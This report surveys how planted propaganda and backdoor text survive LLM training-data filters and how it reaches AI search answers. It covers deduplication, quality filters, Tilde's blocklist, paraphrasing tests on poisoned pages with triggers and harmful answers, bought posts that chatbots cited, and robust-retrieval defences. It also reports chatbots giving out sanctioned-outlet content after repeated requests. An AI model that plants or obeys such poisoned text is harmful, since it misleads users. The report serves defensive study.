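MinHash also misses copied passages inside longer pages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) deduplicated a corpus of old Polish texts and found that about 6% of 2,944 sampled documents still had at least half their text elsewhere in the corpus. Planted comments are even harder to detect. If two 500-word pages carry the same 38-word comment and share nothing else, their similarity is below 0.04. This is presumably why deduplication didn't affect how many planted comments survived when Graf and colleagues tested it.

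Software can also compare meaning. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a paper on automated fact-checking, describes a second pass that turns each claim into a list of numbers representing its content and removes claims whose lists are too similar. Such a pass might merge 30 paraphrases of the port story, but also 30 newspapers' separate reports on an election. The loss of data can be large. For *ManufactuBERT* (2025), a model for the manufacturing industry, MinHash and a comparison of meaning together removed about 80% of the documents.

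The effect of removing duplicates also depends on which copy the developer keeps. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranks the two documents in a pair by source and quality, then removes the lower-ranked one. A developer who ranks Wikipedia above unknown sites would therefore keep the original Wikipedia page and remove the Social Design Agency's altered copy.

### When copies add weight

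Some developers remove duplicate documents but let the number of copies influence training. FineWeb-2 recorded how many near-copies each document had, then checked which documents its quality filters removed. Removal rates were highest for documents with no copies and for the most heavily copied 0.1%. FineWeb-2 therefore repeated documents ten times if their number of copies had the lowest removal rate, and did not repeat them if the rate was above average. This "rehydration" generally improved the models.

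*Gaperon* (2025) reports using the same weights to train a French and English model. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a paper on a European Portuguese corpus, describes weights that rise with the number of copies up to a cap. With such weights, a campaigner who posted one article on a moderate number of domains could make it count several times, even though deduplication had left only one copy. The cap stops crude spam, but 30 copies of a planted story look much like a news agency's report reprinted in 30 newspapers.

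In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) filter Arabic, Turkish and Hindi documents by how many existing corpora contain them, rather than by how many copies there are. They keep a document if it appears in at least two corpora, treating each corpus as an independent "vote" for the document's quality. A model trained on their Arabic selection scored 0.161 on a set of tests, compared with 0.154 for a model trained on the best single corpus.

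Publishing a text on extra domains doesn't directly add votes under this system, which is an advantage over counting copies. But the votes aren't very independent, because most of the corpora come from web crawls, and one of them, CulturaX, includes text from a multilingual version of another, C4. A planted page that passes one developer's filters will probably pass similar filters elsewhere.

### Language and quality filters

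A language filter removes pages in the wrong language but doesn't check whether pages are true. Quality filters remove a lot of junk. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines tools that people use against AI crawlers, including Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in a maze of generated pages. Only 3.0% of archived maze pages survived when the researchers ran them through FineWeb's filters. The researchers also searched two released FineWeb crawls, with more than 443 million documents, and found one of the 36 maze pages that Common Crawl had captured, about as many as expected at that survival rate.

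Filters are much worse at catching plausible errors. Code from another tool, Poison Fountain, passed the filters of the StarCoder2 code corpus 93.6% of the time, although 66.5% of the audited code had defects. Planted text from published attacks also passed about as often as clean text.

Graf and colleagues found similar results for comments. Of the pages whose comments remained after extraction, 5.5% passed all the filters with a planted comment and 7.2% with the original one, a difference the team did not consider significant. The page with the comment about gravity in Australia scored about 300 times the minimum for its topic.

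Well-written planted text may even be repeated in the training data. *Olmo 3* describes repeating the best-scoring pages up to seven times. In its example, the lowest-scoring 40% of pages on a topic were discarded and the top 5% were used seven times.

Filters that look for offensive words have a different drawback, because they can remove text that people would keep. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters for hateful, toxic or sexual content on Common Crawl sentences. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, a list of sexual vocabulary flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two students who reviewed 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many disputed cases, so that figure doesn't apply to flagged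 text in general.

None of the four filters targets political content. When Stranisci and colleagues ran a moderation model on sentences that all four had kept, 22.8% of its warnings concerned politically sensitive topics. Such a warning doesn't mean the sentence is false, so removing every sentence flagged this way would also remove a lot of ordinary journalism.

### Blocklists and TildeOpen

Most published blocklists have little to do with propaganda. FineWeb-2's covers adult content. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes lists of toxic sites and a rule that excludes sites that had asked Common Crawl not to crawl them. That rule follows publishers' wishes, but it removes independent newspapers that block crawlers and keeps state outlets that don't. All 118 million state media articles that Li and colleagues found had passed the filters of FineWeb or FineWeb-2.

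The Latvian company Tilde filtered its training data for Russian state propaganda when it built TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. In their March 2026 paper, Bergmanis and colleagues write that they know of no earlier developer that had done this.

They cite VIGINUM's and NewsGuard's reports on the Pravda network, but their stronger argument is about Russian law. Since March 2022, people in Russia have risked up to 15 years in prison for publicly opposing the war in Ukraine, and in 2023 the state tightened its restrictions on speech about LGBT rights. Russian pages on these subjects therefore favour the state's view, because publishing any other view is dangerous. This argument does not depend on what the owners of the Pravda network intend.

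Tilde's staff examined the 300 most frequent domains in each language and blocked known sources of disinformation, including the Pravda network. They identified these sources from public lists, their own lists, and decisions by EU and Latvian authorities. Propaganda remained in the Russian text, so they used software to sort that text into 200 groups by vocabulary and removed groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents, or roughly 4 billion tokens if those documents were of average length. The paper gives no total for the blocked domains.

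Filtering by topic removes documents that criticize the state along with those that support it. Suppose 900 Russian-language documents about the war take the state's side and 100 oppose it, and the filter removes 95% of each group. The remaining 45 and 5 are in the same proportion as before. The filter has greatly reduced the documents' influence if that depends on their number, but has not changed it within Russian-language text if it depends on their share. The model may still learn other views from Ukrainian, Latvian or English text.

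Nobody has tested whether the filter changed TildeOpen's answers. Bergmanis and colleagues could not afford to train a second model without it, and they ran no tests for political bias, partly because few such tests exist for their languages. They warn that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda and may have lost cultural nuance found in Russian forums. A smaller experiment would be affordable. Graf and colleagues trained their largest model in about nine hours, so Tilde could train two models of that size on its data, one with the filter and one without, and compare their answers in Russian.

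A classifier that reads the text could catch articles that a blocklist misses because another site has reposted them. *SWARM* (2026) provides 2,183 human-labelled search results for training and testing detectors of Russian propaganda. But when the target is rare, many of the pages a detector flags will be false positives. State media account for 0.19% of English pages in FineWeb, or 1,900 in a million. In a sample of a million pages, a detector that caught 90% of state media pages and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 1,710 state media pages and 9,981 others, so a developer who removed every flagged page would lose nearly six other pages for each state media page.

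### Who decides what counts as propaganda

Such filters give developers power over which political views a model learns. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the methods work equally well for anyone who defines what content is unwanted. They cite reporting that Chinese AI companies remove "problematic" information from training data and build lists of forbidden keywords in categories such as inciting the subversion of state power. They also point out that a model can't supply information missing from its pretraining data unless post-training or the prompt provides it.

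Tilde replies that EU sanctions law requires it to block the domains. This only moves the decision from the company to governments, and a Chinese developer could say the same about Chinese law.

Tilde has a better reply in its account of Russian censorship. The Russian state has already decided what people may publish, so a developer who doesn't filter the text keeps the results of that decision. Tilde's filter also affects only its own model, while Russian law silences the speaker everywhere. That is a good reason to correct the imbalance, but adding Russian-language journalism from outside Russia would do so without removing all discussion of a subject, which the censorship doesn't justify.

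A developer could also filter networks by their conduct instead of their opinions, for example by blocking any network that hides its common ownership. Glassbridge would then fall under the same rule as a network run for a Western government. If the developer published the blocked domains and the amount of text removed, outsiders could check whether it applied the rule fairly. Ball and Hackemann, who accept that some filtering is necessary, also call for better audits and for competition between models.

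### Rewriting the training text

Graf and colleagues also tested whether planted text survives when a language model rewrites web pages before training. For each kind of attack, they used 257 to 310 pages that had passed the quality filters with the planted text in place. GPT-4o-mini then paraphrased each page, one paragraph at a time, in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | What the researchers looked for | Pages where it survived |
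|---|---|---|
| Trigger followed by random characters | Trigger and random characters | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repetition of the earlier text | The repetition | 1.0% |
| Trigger followed by a harmful answer | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Trigger followed by a harmful answer | The harmful answer | 70.0% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting destroyed most triggers because they were meaningless strings, which a good paraphrase leaves out. But a good paraphrase would keep the port story or a claim about Boeing, because these have meaning. Rewriting might also improve the port story's style.

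The researchers used one rewriting model and one instruction, and did not train a model on the rewritten text. A different instruction could tell the rewriting model to leave out doubtful claims, but the model would then have to identify which claims were false.

### Proposed defences that nobody has tried

Graf and colleagues propose several defences against planted comments, but their paper includes no test of any of them.

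| Defence | How it would work | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate treatment of comments | Remove comments before extracting text, or filter them separately | Loses useful discussion |
| Filtering by provenance | Flag pages where anyone can post without an account, or give them less weight | Penalizes honest pages that allow comments |
| Comparison across crawls | Flag pages where new comments have appeared since an earlier crawl | Flags ordinary conversations too |
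| Controls on websites | Require accounts, limit the rate of posting, and moderate comments | Depends on many site owners |

The last of these may be easier than it looks, because 85.2% of the pages with comment systems ran on WordPress, so a change to its default settings could reach many of them. Developers would also lose fairly little training data by removing comments, since few pages have any.

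None of this would stop a campaigner who owns the site, but developers could also compare whole domains across crawls. If a domain that once belonged to a nonprofit, such as CGS.org, suddenly carried thousands of articles on unrelated subjects, the developer could ignore everything published after the change. This would not work for a newly registered port site, which has no earlier version to compare. Developers could exclude all new domains for a year or two, but they would lose legitimate new sites as well.

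### What developers disclose

Developers of open models disclose the most about their filters. *Olmo 3* gives document counts for each stage, and Bergmanis and colleagues describe their filters in detail, citing the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act.

Ball and Hackemann draw on Meta's paper about its Llama 3 models for their list of established practices, which includes removing duplicates, personal information, and domains with unsafe, adult or low-quality content. Coordinated propaganda isn't on the list, though a developer could block the Pravda network as unsafe or low-quality without saying so. Tilde's belief that it was the first to filter for state propaganda therefore applies only to published work.

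A company has a reason to keep its blocklist secret, because anyone running a flooding campaign who saw it would know which domains to abandon. The company could still publish the number of blocked domains and the amount of text removed in each language. Outsiders could then tell whether it filters for propaganda at all, and the figures wouldn't help a campaigner much.

### Small languages

Strict filtering does the most harm in languages that have little text. FineWeb-2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 203 of them have at least 10,000 documents. Tilde had 397 billion tokens of English, 9.8 billion of Latvian and about 10 million of Latgalian, a regional language of Latvia. At 1,000 tokens a page, 10,000 planted pages would equal the entire Latgalian corpus in size. Tilde also repeated its text in most of the smaller languages, by a factor of up to about 2.4, so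 the model would train more than once on any planted page that survived filtering.

Filtering out all state media would remove few English pages from FineWeb, but it would cut the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2 from 166,000 to about 136,000. Many of the lost pages would presumably contain ordinary news and correct grammar that a model could learn from. Keeping them lets governments supply a large share of the model's Uyghur training data.

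A smaller corpus is sometimes better for training. FineWeb-2 tested different thresholds for its language filter, and the best one for Swahili removed almost 65% of the pages. For some small languages, more than 90% of the text labeled as that language was actually in a larger, related one. Those filters removed text that was no use for learning the intended language. Filtering out propaganda could remove useful text, since a state newspaper in Uyghur may be among the best-written sources available in that language.

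A small corpus is practical to check by hand. Tilde's staff manually checked the most frequent domains in each of their languages. A few people who read Uyghur could do the same for the main sites in a corpus of 166,000 pages, then remove the political pages of a state newspaper and keep its weather reports and recipes.

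## How well ranking sources by trust works

A chatbot that searches the web can give a report in a national newspaper more weight than the same words on a site registered last week. Using domain trust this way can limit the influence of planted pages without anyone having to judge whether their text is true.

### How a chatbot chooses its pages

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a step between the search and the answer in which a second model reranks the candidate pages by relevance and credibility. Companies reveal little about how their AI search tools select sources, so researchers mostly infer it from the links in finished answers.

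In mid-2025, Zhang, Ye and colleagues ran 55,936 queries through six AI search engines and through Google and Bing for *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025). They report that Gemini depends on Google for its results and that Grok, by its own account, uses no outside provider. ChatGPT probably relies on Bing, since the spread of its citations across domains differed significantly from Google's but not from Bing's.

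AI search and conventional search can use the same index and still return different sources. Of the domains in the study, 38% appeared in both kinds of search and 37% only in AI answers. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) also reports little overlap between AI engines' sources and Google's top ten results, based on 1,000 requests for rankings such as the most reliable smartphones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI engines break a question into narrower ones before searching. If so, a planted page that doesn't rank for the user's question could still reach the answer through a narrower search, where it has fewer competitors.

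AI answers, except ChatGPT's, also draw on less popular sites than Google's results do. The median site that Copilot cited ranked 3,912th in the world by traffic, compared with 746th for Google's results and 713th for ChatGPT.

Liu and colleagues put 120 questions to each of ten AI search platforms in March 2026 and collected 17,211 citations. The share of citations going to a platform's 20 most-cited domains ranged from 20.5% on DeepSeek to 70.8% on Wenxin, from the Chinese search company Baidu. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that the top 25 domains received 16% of Copilot's citations and 28% to 32% of those from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary search results were slightly more concentrated than AI search citations.

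These figures can become outdated quickly. Grok gave no source in 82% of its answers in the 2025 study, but averaged 52 links per question in the 2026 study.

Commercial ties may also affect which sources a chatbot cites. Baidu's own sites made up 24.4% of the citations from Wenxin, its chatbot, nearly 14 times their share on the other platforms. Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, favoured ByteDance's sites almost as strongly. This could be deliberate, or each company's index could simply cover its own sites best. The effect of licences is harder to assess. ChatGPT cited Reuters and the Associated Press (AP) more often than ordinary search engines returned them, and OpenAI has had a licensing agreement with AP since 2023, but a chatbot might favour news agencies without any contract.

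### What a new domain is worth

Ranking sources by trust limits the influence a campaigner can gain by registering many domains. A thousand domains cost about $15,000, but they start with almost no weight if sites have to earn it through links, age or an editor's review. If an established newspaper counts as 1 and a new site as 0.001, the thousand sites together count only as much as one newspaper. TrustRank is based on this idea, which avoids the weakness of rankings that treat every site alike.

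Liu and colleagues tested how much the site matters by publishing five pairs of matching articles about little-known places. They put one article from each pair on a platform that AI search often cited and the other on a site it cited rarely or never. The article on the often-cited platform appeared in answers first every time. The other sites needed at least 20 posts to get any response, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site brought no citation within a week.

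Ranking sources by trust therefore seems to hinder flooding, at least when the posts are all on one unknown site. The experiment doesn't show what 40 separate new sites would achieve, and a week may be too short for a search engine to find a new site. Guerra and colleagues got pages from new sites into answers after submitting the sites to Google, though these pages appeared only about half as often as pages on an older domain.

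Attackers may need to spend little to flood a data void, a topic that few pages cover. If only five pages match a query about a secret sale and four of them are planted, ranking by trust can reorder the pages but can't exclude the planted ones. A search engine could exclude them by requiring a minimum level of trust, but that would leave many obscure questions with no sources.

A site can easily give itself some of the features that go with being cited. When Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell domains that only AI engines cited from those that only Google or Bing returned, the number of outgoing links was the second most useful feature. Pages cited by AI engines were also slightly easier to read. A site can link to as many newspapers as it likes without needing any of them to link back. These are correlations, and nobody outside the companies knows whether their software is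 more likely to cite a page because it has these features.

### Borrowed trust

A campaigner who can't earn trust can publish on a site that already has it. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary users could post on an average of 8.2 of the ten domains each AI platform cited most. These domains include Reddit, which Google AI and Grok cited most, and YouTube, which Perplexity cited most. The team tried to open accounts and post on 22 such services, and 15 had low or medium barriers to both.

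The team tested whether such posts show up in AI search answers by inventing a concept that no website mentioned and publishing articles about it on nine platforms. Eight of the ten AI search platforms cited one of the articles within seven days. The table gives the rates for each kind of subject, counting only answers from the day an AI search platform first cited the team's articles.

| Subject | AI platforms that cited it | Answers citing the articles | Answers repeating planted details |
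|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on a widely discussed subject | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

These rates look high because they exclude the platforms that never cited the articles and, for the others, the days before they first did. Across all subjects, platforms and days, 17.5% of answers cited the articles and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. The weak result for the widely discussed subject fits the idea that existing pages compete with planted ones, though the subjects also differed in other ways.

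Posts on trusted platforms can also be bought. The team paid a marketing firm $14 to promote another invented research topic. Within 28 minutes, the firm delivered 13 posts on five platforms, at about $1.08 a post, less than a tenth of the cost of a new domain. Within another hour, Doubao had cited one of the posts and repeated its invented terms. The posts came from accounts with histories in unrelated lines of business, so trusting only established accounts would not have stopped them. A single purchase can't establish a success rate, but it shows how little such posts can cost.

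Removing a planted post may not end its influence at once. Liu and colleagues deleted all their articles after eleven days, but Doubao still cited the ones about the invented concept on each of the next four days.

Trust can also pass to an owner or institution that didn't earn it. The buyer of an expired domain, such as the former nonprofit address CGS.org, may inherit its inbound links. An imitation think tank has no such history, but it can attract links from writers who mistake it for a real one. The Pravda network gained links from Wikipedia, where editors had cited a site that once looked like ordinary local news. In each case the link or the history is genuine, and a ranking system can't easily detect that it is no longer good evidence that the site can be trusted.

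### Rules against mass-produced pages

Google's spam policies address several of these weaknesses. Since March 2024 they have prohibited mass-produced pages whose main purpose is to manipulate rankings, whether people or software write them. They also prohibit buying an expired domain to exploit its reputation, and placing outside content on an established site mainly to benefit from its ranking. The last rule exempts ordinary forum posts. Banning those would effectively ban Reddit, but the exemption leaves open the route that worked best for Liu and colleagues.

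It is unclear how well such rules work. Graphite's audit of Google was more reassuring than He and Govindan's audit of Bing, but neither compared results before and after a rule changed.

*Synthetic Sources?* looked at the pages AI search engines cite. Its detector flagged all 194 cited pages from five sites as AI-generated; these were among the nine sites with the most AI-generated pages in the sample. It also flagged 61 of 520 cited Reddit pages (12%) and 44 of 1,078 pages from PMC, an archive of biomedical research (4%). These figures don't show how many of the pages broke a spam rule, because those rules depend on a page's purpose, and a researcher who polishes an abstract with a language model isn't breaking them.

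Liu and colleagues suggest that AI search companies instead look for patterns across posts, such as near-identical text appearing on several platforms within minutes, or an account that abruptly changes subject. The posts the researchers bought would have been good candidates for this kind of detection. They also suggest limiting how much any one domain can contribute to an answer, though they tested none of these ideas. The limit would reward a campaigner for spreading pages over more domains, as Common Crawl's quotas do.

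### Labels for the model

A developer can also attach a credibility rating to each retrieved page and tell the model to take it into account. That might be necessary, because experiments by Wan and colleagues suggest that, by default, a text's relevance to the question influences models more than signs of its reliability.

Good labels are scarce, however. Zhang and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which cover only part of the web, and 51% of the ratings gave a category without a full score. On the team's scale from −10 to 10, Wikipedia scored −0.9 and bing.com scored 6.3, so a chatbot that ranked sources by these scores would put a page from Bing above a Wikipedia article. The scores also affected how the search tools were rated. Bing was rated the most credible search engine largely because 28% of the rated sites in its results were bing.com itself. Gemini scored lowest,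 and 41% of its citations to rated sites were to Wikipedia.

### Answering from each page separately

Another defence limits how much any single page can influence the answer. In an ordinary system the model reads all the retrieved pages together, so one persuasive page can determine the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, in which the model answers separately from each page or small group of pages. One version then extracts keywords from each answer and keeps those that appear in enough of the answers. The model writes its final answer from these keywords without seeing the pages again.

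The simplest version of the idea is a majority vote. Suppose a chatbot retrieves ten honest pages about who owns the port. Seven name the government, one wrongly names the foreign navy, and two don't name an owner. Each planted page that enters the top ten displaces an honest page, which in the worst case is one that named the government.

| Planted pages among the ten | Answers naming the government | Answers naming the navy |
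|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 |

The correct answer is safe when its lead among the remaining honest pages is greater than k′, the number of planted pages. With two planted pages, the lead is 5 − 1 = 4, which is enough. With three, it is 4 − 1 = 3, which allows a tie, so the vote tolerates at most two. This guarantee holds whatever the planted pages contain, because each has only one vote.

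Xiang and colleagues mostly tested RobustRAG with one planted page among ten. Without an attack, it correctly answered 71% of a set of questions about recent news, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. It could guarantee a correct answer to 38% of the questions no matter what the attacker wrote in the planted text, while the ordinary system could guarantee none. RobustRAG reduced the success rate of known attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

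These are good results against an attacker who gets one page into the top ten. The method is based on the assumption that planted pages will be few, because outranking many reputable sites is difficult. But someone who owns several well-placed sites can publish the port story on all of them, and each site gets a separate vote. If the software could detect that four planted pages had one owner, it could give them a single vote as a group, and the government would win by three to two. RobustRAG groups pages by their position in the results, regardless of who owns them.

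The vote fails in a data void. Of the five pages about the secret sale, four are planted, so the false answer wins four to one. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that robust answers are possible only if useful honest pages outnumber malicious ones.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) adds the search ranking to this approach. The method also gets an answer from each page, then uses a second model to find pairs of answers that contradict each other. It keeps the largest set of pages with no contradictions between them, choosing higher-ranked pages if two sets are equally large. The researchers prove that for large result sets the method very probably excludes every planted page if planted pages make up at most a fifth of the results and the contradiction test is accurate enough. If the test never makes a mistake, the method can handle any share below half.

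The five pages about the sale show how little the ranking may help. The four planted pages agree with each other and the local journalist's post contradicts them all, so the planted pages form the largest consistent set. The software therefore discards the journalist's post even if it ranks first. Its rank would matter only if both sides had the same number of pages.

Shen and colleagues also describe a version for larger result sets that samples pages according to weights such as PageRank. This makes better use of domain trust, because pages on low-weight sites enter fewer samples. The method relies on search engines to make high weights hard to get, but a post on a trusted platform may easily gain the platform's high weight. Xiang and colleagues are more cautious and assume an attacker can manipulate ranking.

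A system that answers from each page separately needs at least ten calls to the model to read ten pages, and it can miss an answer that depends on combining facts from two pages. Shen and colleagues criticise RobustRAG for losing information and struggling with longer, more complex answers. They report that their own method does better on both counts and also resists attacks better.

### Sanctioned outlets

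None of these methods would keep out RT, a state broadcaster with a long history and many inbound links. Domain trust helps against false identities, but RT's identity is real. A chatbot that should not use RT needs a blocklist that includes it.

The European Union blocked RT and Sputnik soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In June and August 2026, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) tested whether chatbots would reproduce material from sanctioned outlets. According to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda*, all three supplied summaries, links and verbatim excerpts, often without mentioning the sanctions. Mistral's chatbot and Gemini resisted at first but complied after repeated requests. Only Meta AI refused throughout, which shows that a company can enforce a list of sanctioned outlets.

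The test requests named the outlets, and some asked for alternative sources if direct access was blocked. Playtech's *ChatGPT, Grok și Claude au distribuit știri din presa rusă sancționată* points out that the test therefore shows a gap in enforcement, but not how often ordinary users receive material from these outlets. Anthropic said it was evaluating its web search to correct cases where users see less credible sources, and OpenAI said it was examining the findings.

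The audit by Maristany de las Casas is closer to ordinary use because its questions did not ask for Russian outlets by name. The Insider reports that chatbots cited Russian sources in 28.5% of answers about conscription in Ukraine and perceptions of NATO, but in 10% or fewer of answers about war crimes or refugees. A list of blocked domains would have blocked only some of these citations. Grok, for example, cited posts on X by people who work for RT. In a separate test by RSF, Mistral's chatbot found material reposted on other platforms.

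Some users follow chatbots' links to propaganda sites. Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026) describes an analysis by Insight News Media, which attributed to chatbots at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites in the last quarter of 2025. ChatGPT sent RT more than 88,000 of them, a tiny number compared with RT's other traffic, according to 24tv.ua's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою*. Claude supplied almost 10% of referrals to the Pravda network's main site. The visitors may have asked for these sites, and the count leaves out people who read a chatbot's summary without clicking.

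### Who loses

Trust weights make it harder for any new source to have influence, including an honest one. In the earlier example, a new site counted as 0.001. Four planted pages on new domains would total 0.004, so a single denial in an established newspaper would easily outweigh them. But if the only denial is on a local journalist's new blog, it counts as 0.001, and the planted pages outweigh it four to one. Trust weights help least on subjects that established publishers have not covered, which is also where planted pages are most effective.

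New and local sites would lose readers as well. AI search currently cites more little-visited sites than Google does, and a stricter trust requirement could end that. A village newspaper may never attract links from outside its district, so a system that counts links will rate it as untrustworthy even if its reporting is careful.

Ranking sources by trust can also put dissenting journalists at a disadvantage. If a government takes over a newspaper and the staff leave to start their own, the old newspaper keeps its domain, age and links, while the new one starts without any links or history. An editor reviewing both sites might see what had happened, but software that measures links and age would favour the government's newspaper for years.

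Human reviewers bring their own judgments. Li and colleagues' dataset uses State Media Monitor's ratings, which classify the outlets behind all of South Africa's English state media pages and 85.5% of Spain's as government-controlled. A chatbot that blocked every outlet in that category would exclude Al Jazeera and Voice of America along with RT. A narrower blocklist would require someone to decide which state outlets are acceptable, and a government, a ratings company and a chatbot's owner would probably choose differently.

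Those choices matter more as people rely on fewer search systems. A publisher that a dominant chatbot ranks as untrustworthy may lose much of its audience without learning why, whereas one that a newspaper refuses to quote can approach another newspaper. The Chinese platforms favor their owners' sites, which shows that a company's choice of sources can match its commercial interests. Publishing the criteria and letting sites appeal would help honest publishers, but it would also help campaigners work out what to imitate. That risk is smaller for requirements that are hard to fake, such as a named owner whose identity the search company has checked, though a dissident who has to stay anonymous could not meet that one.
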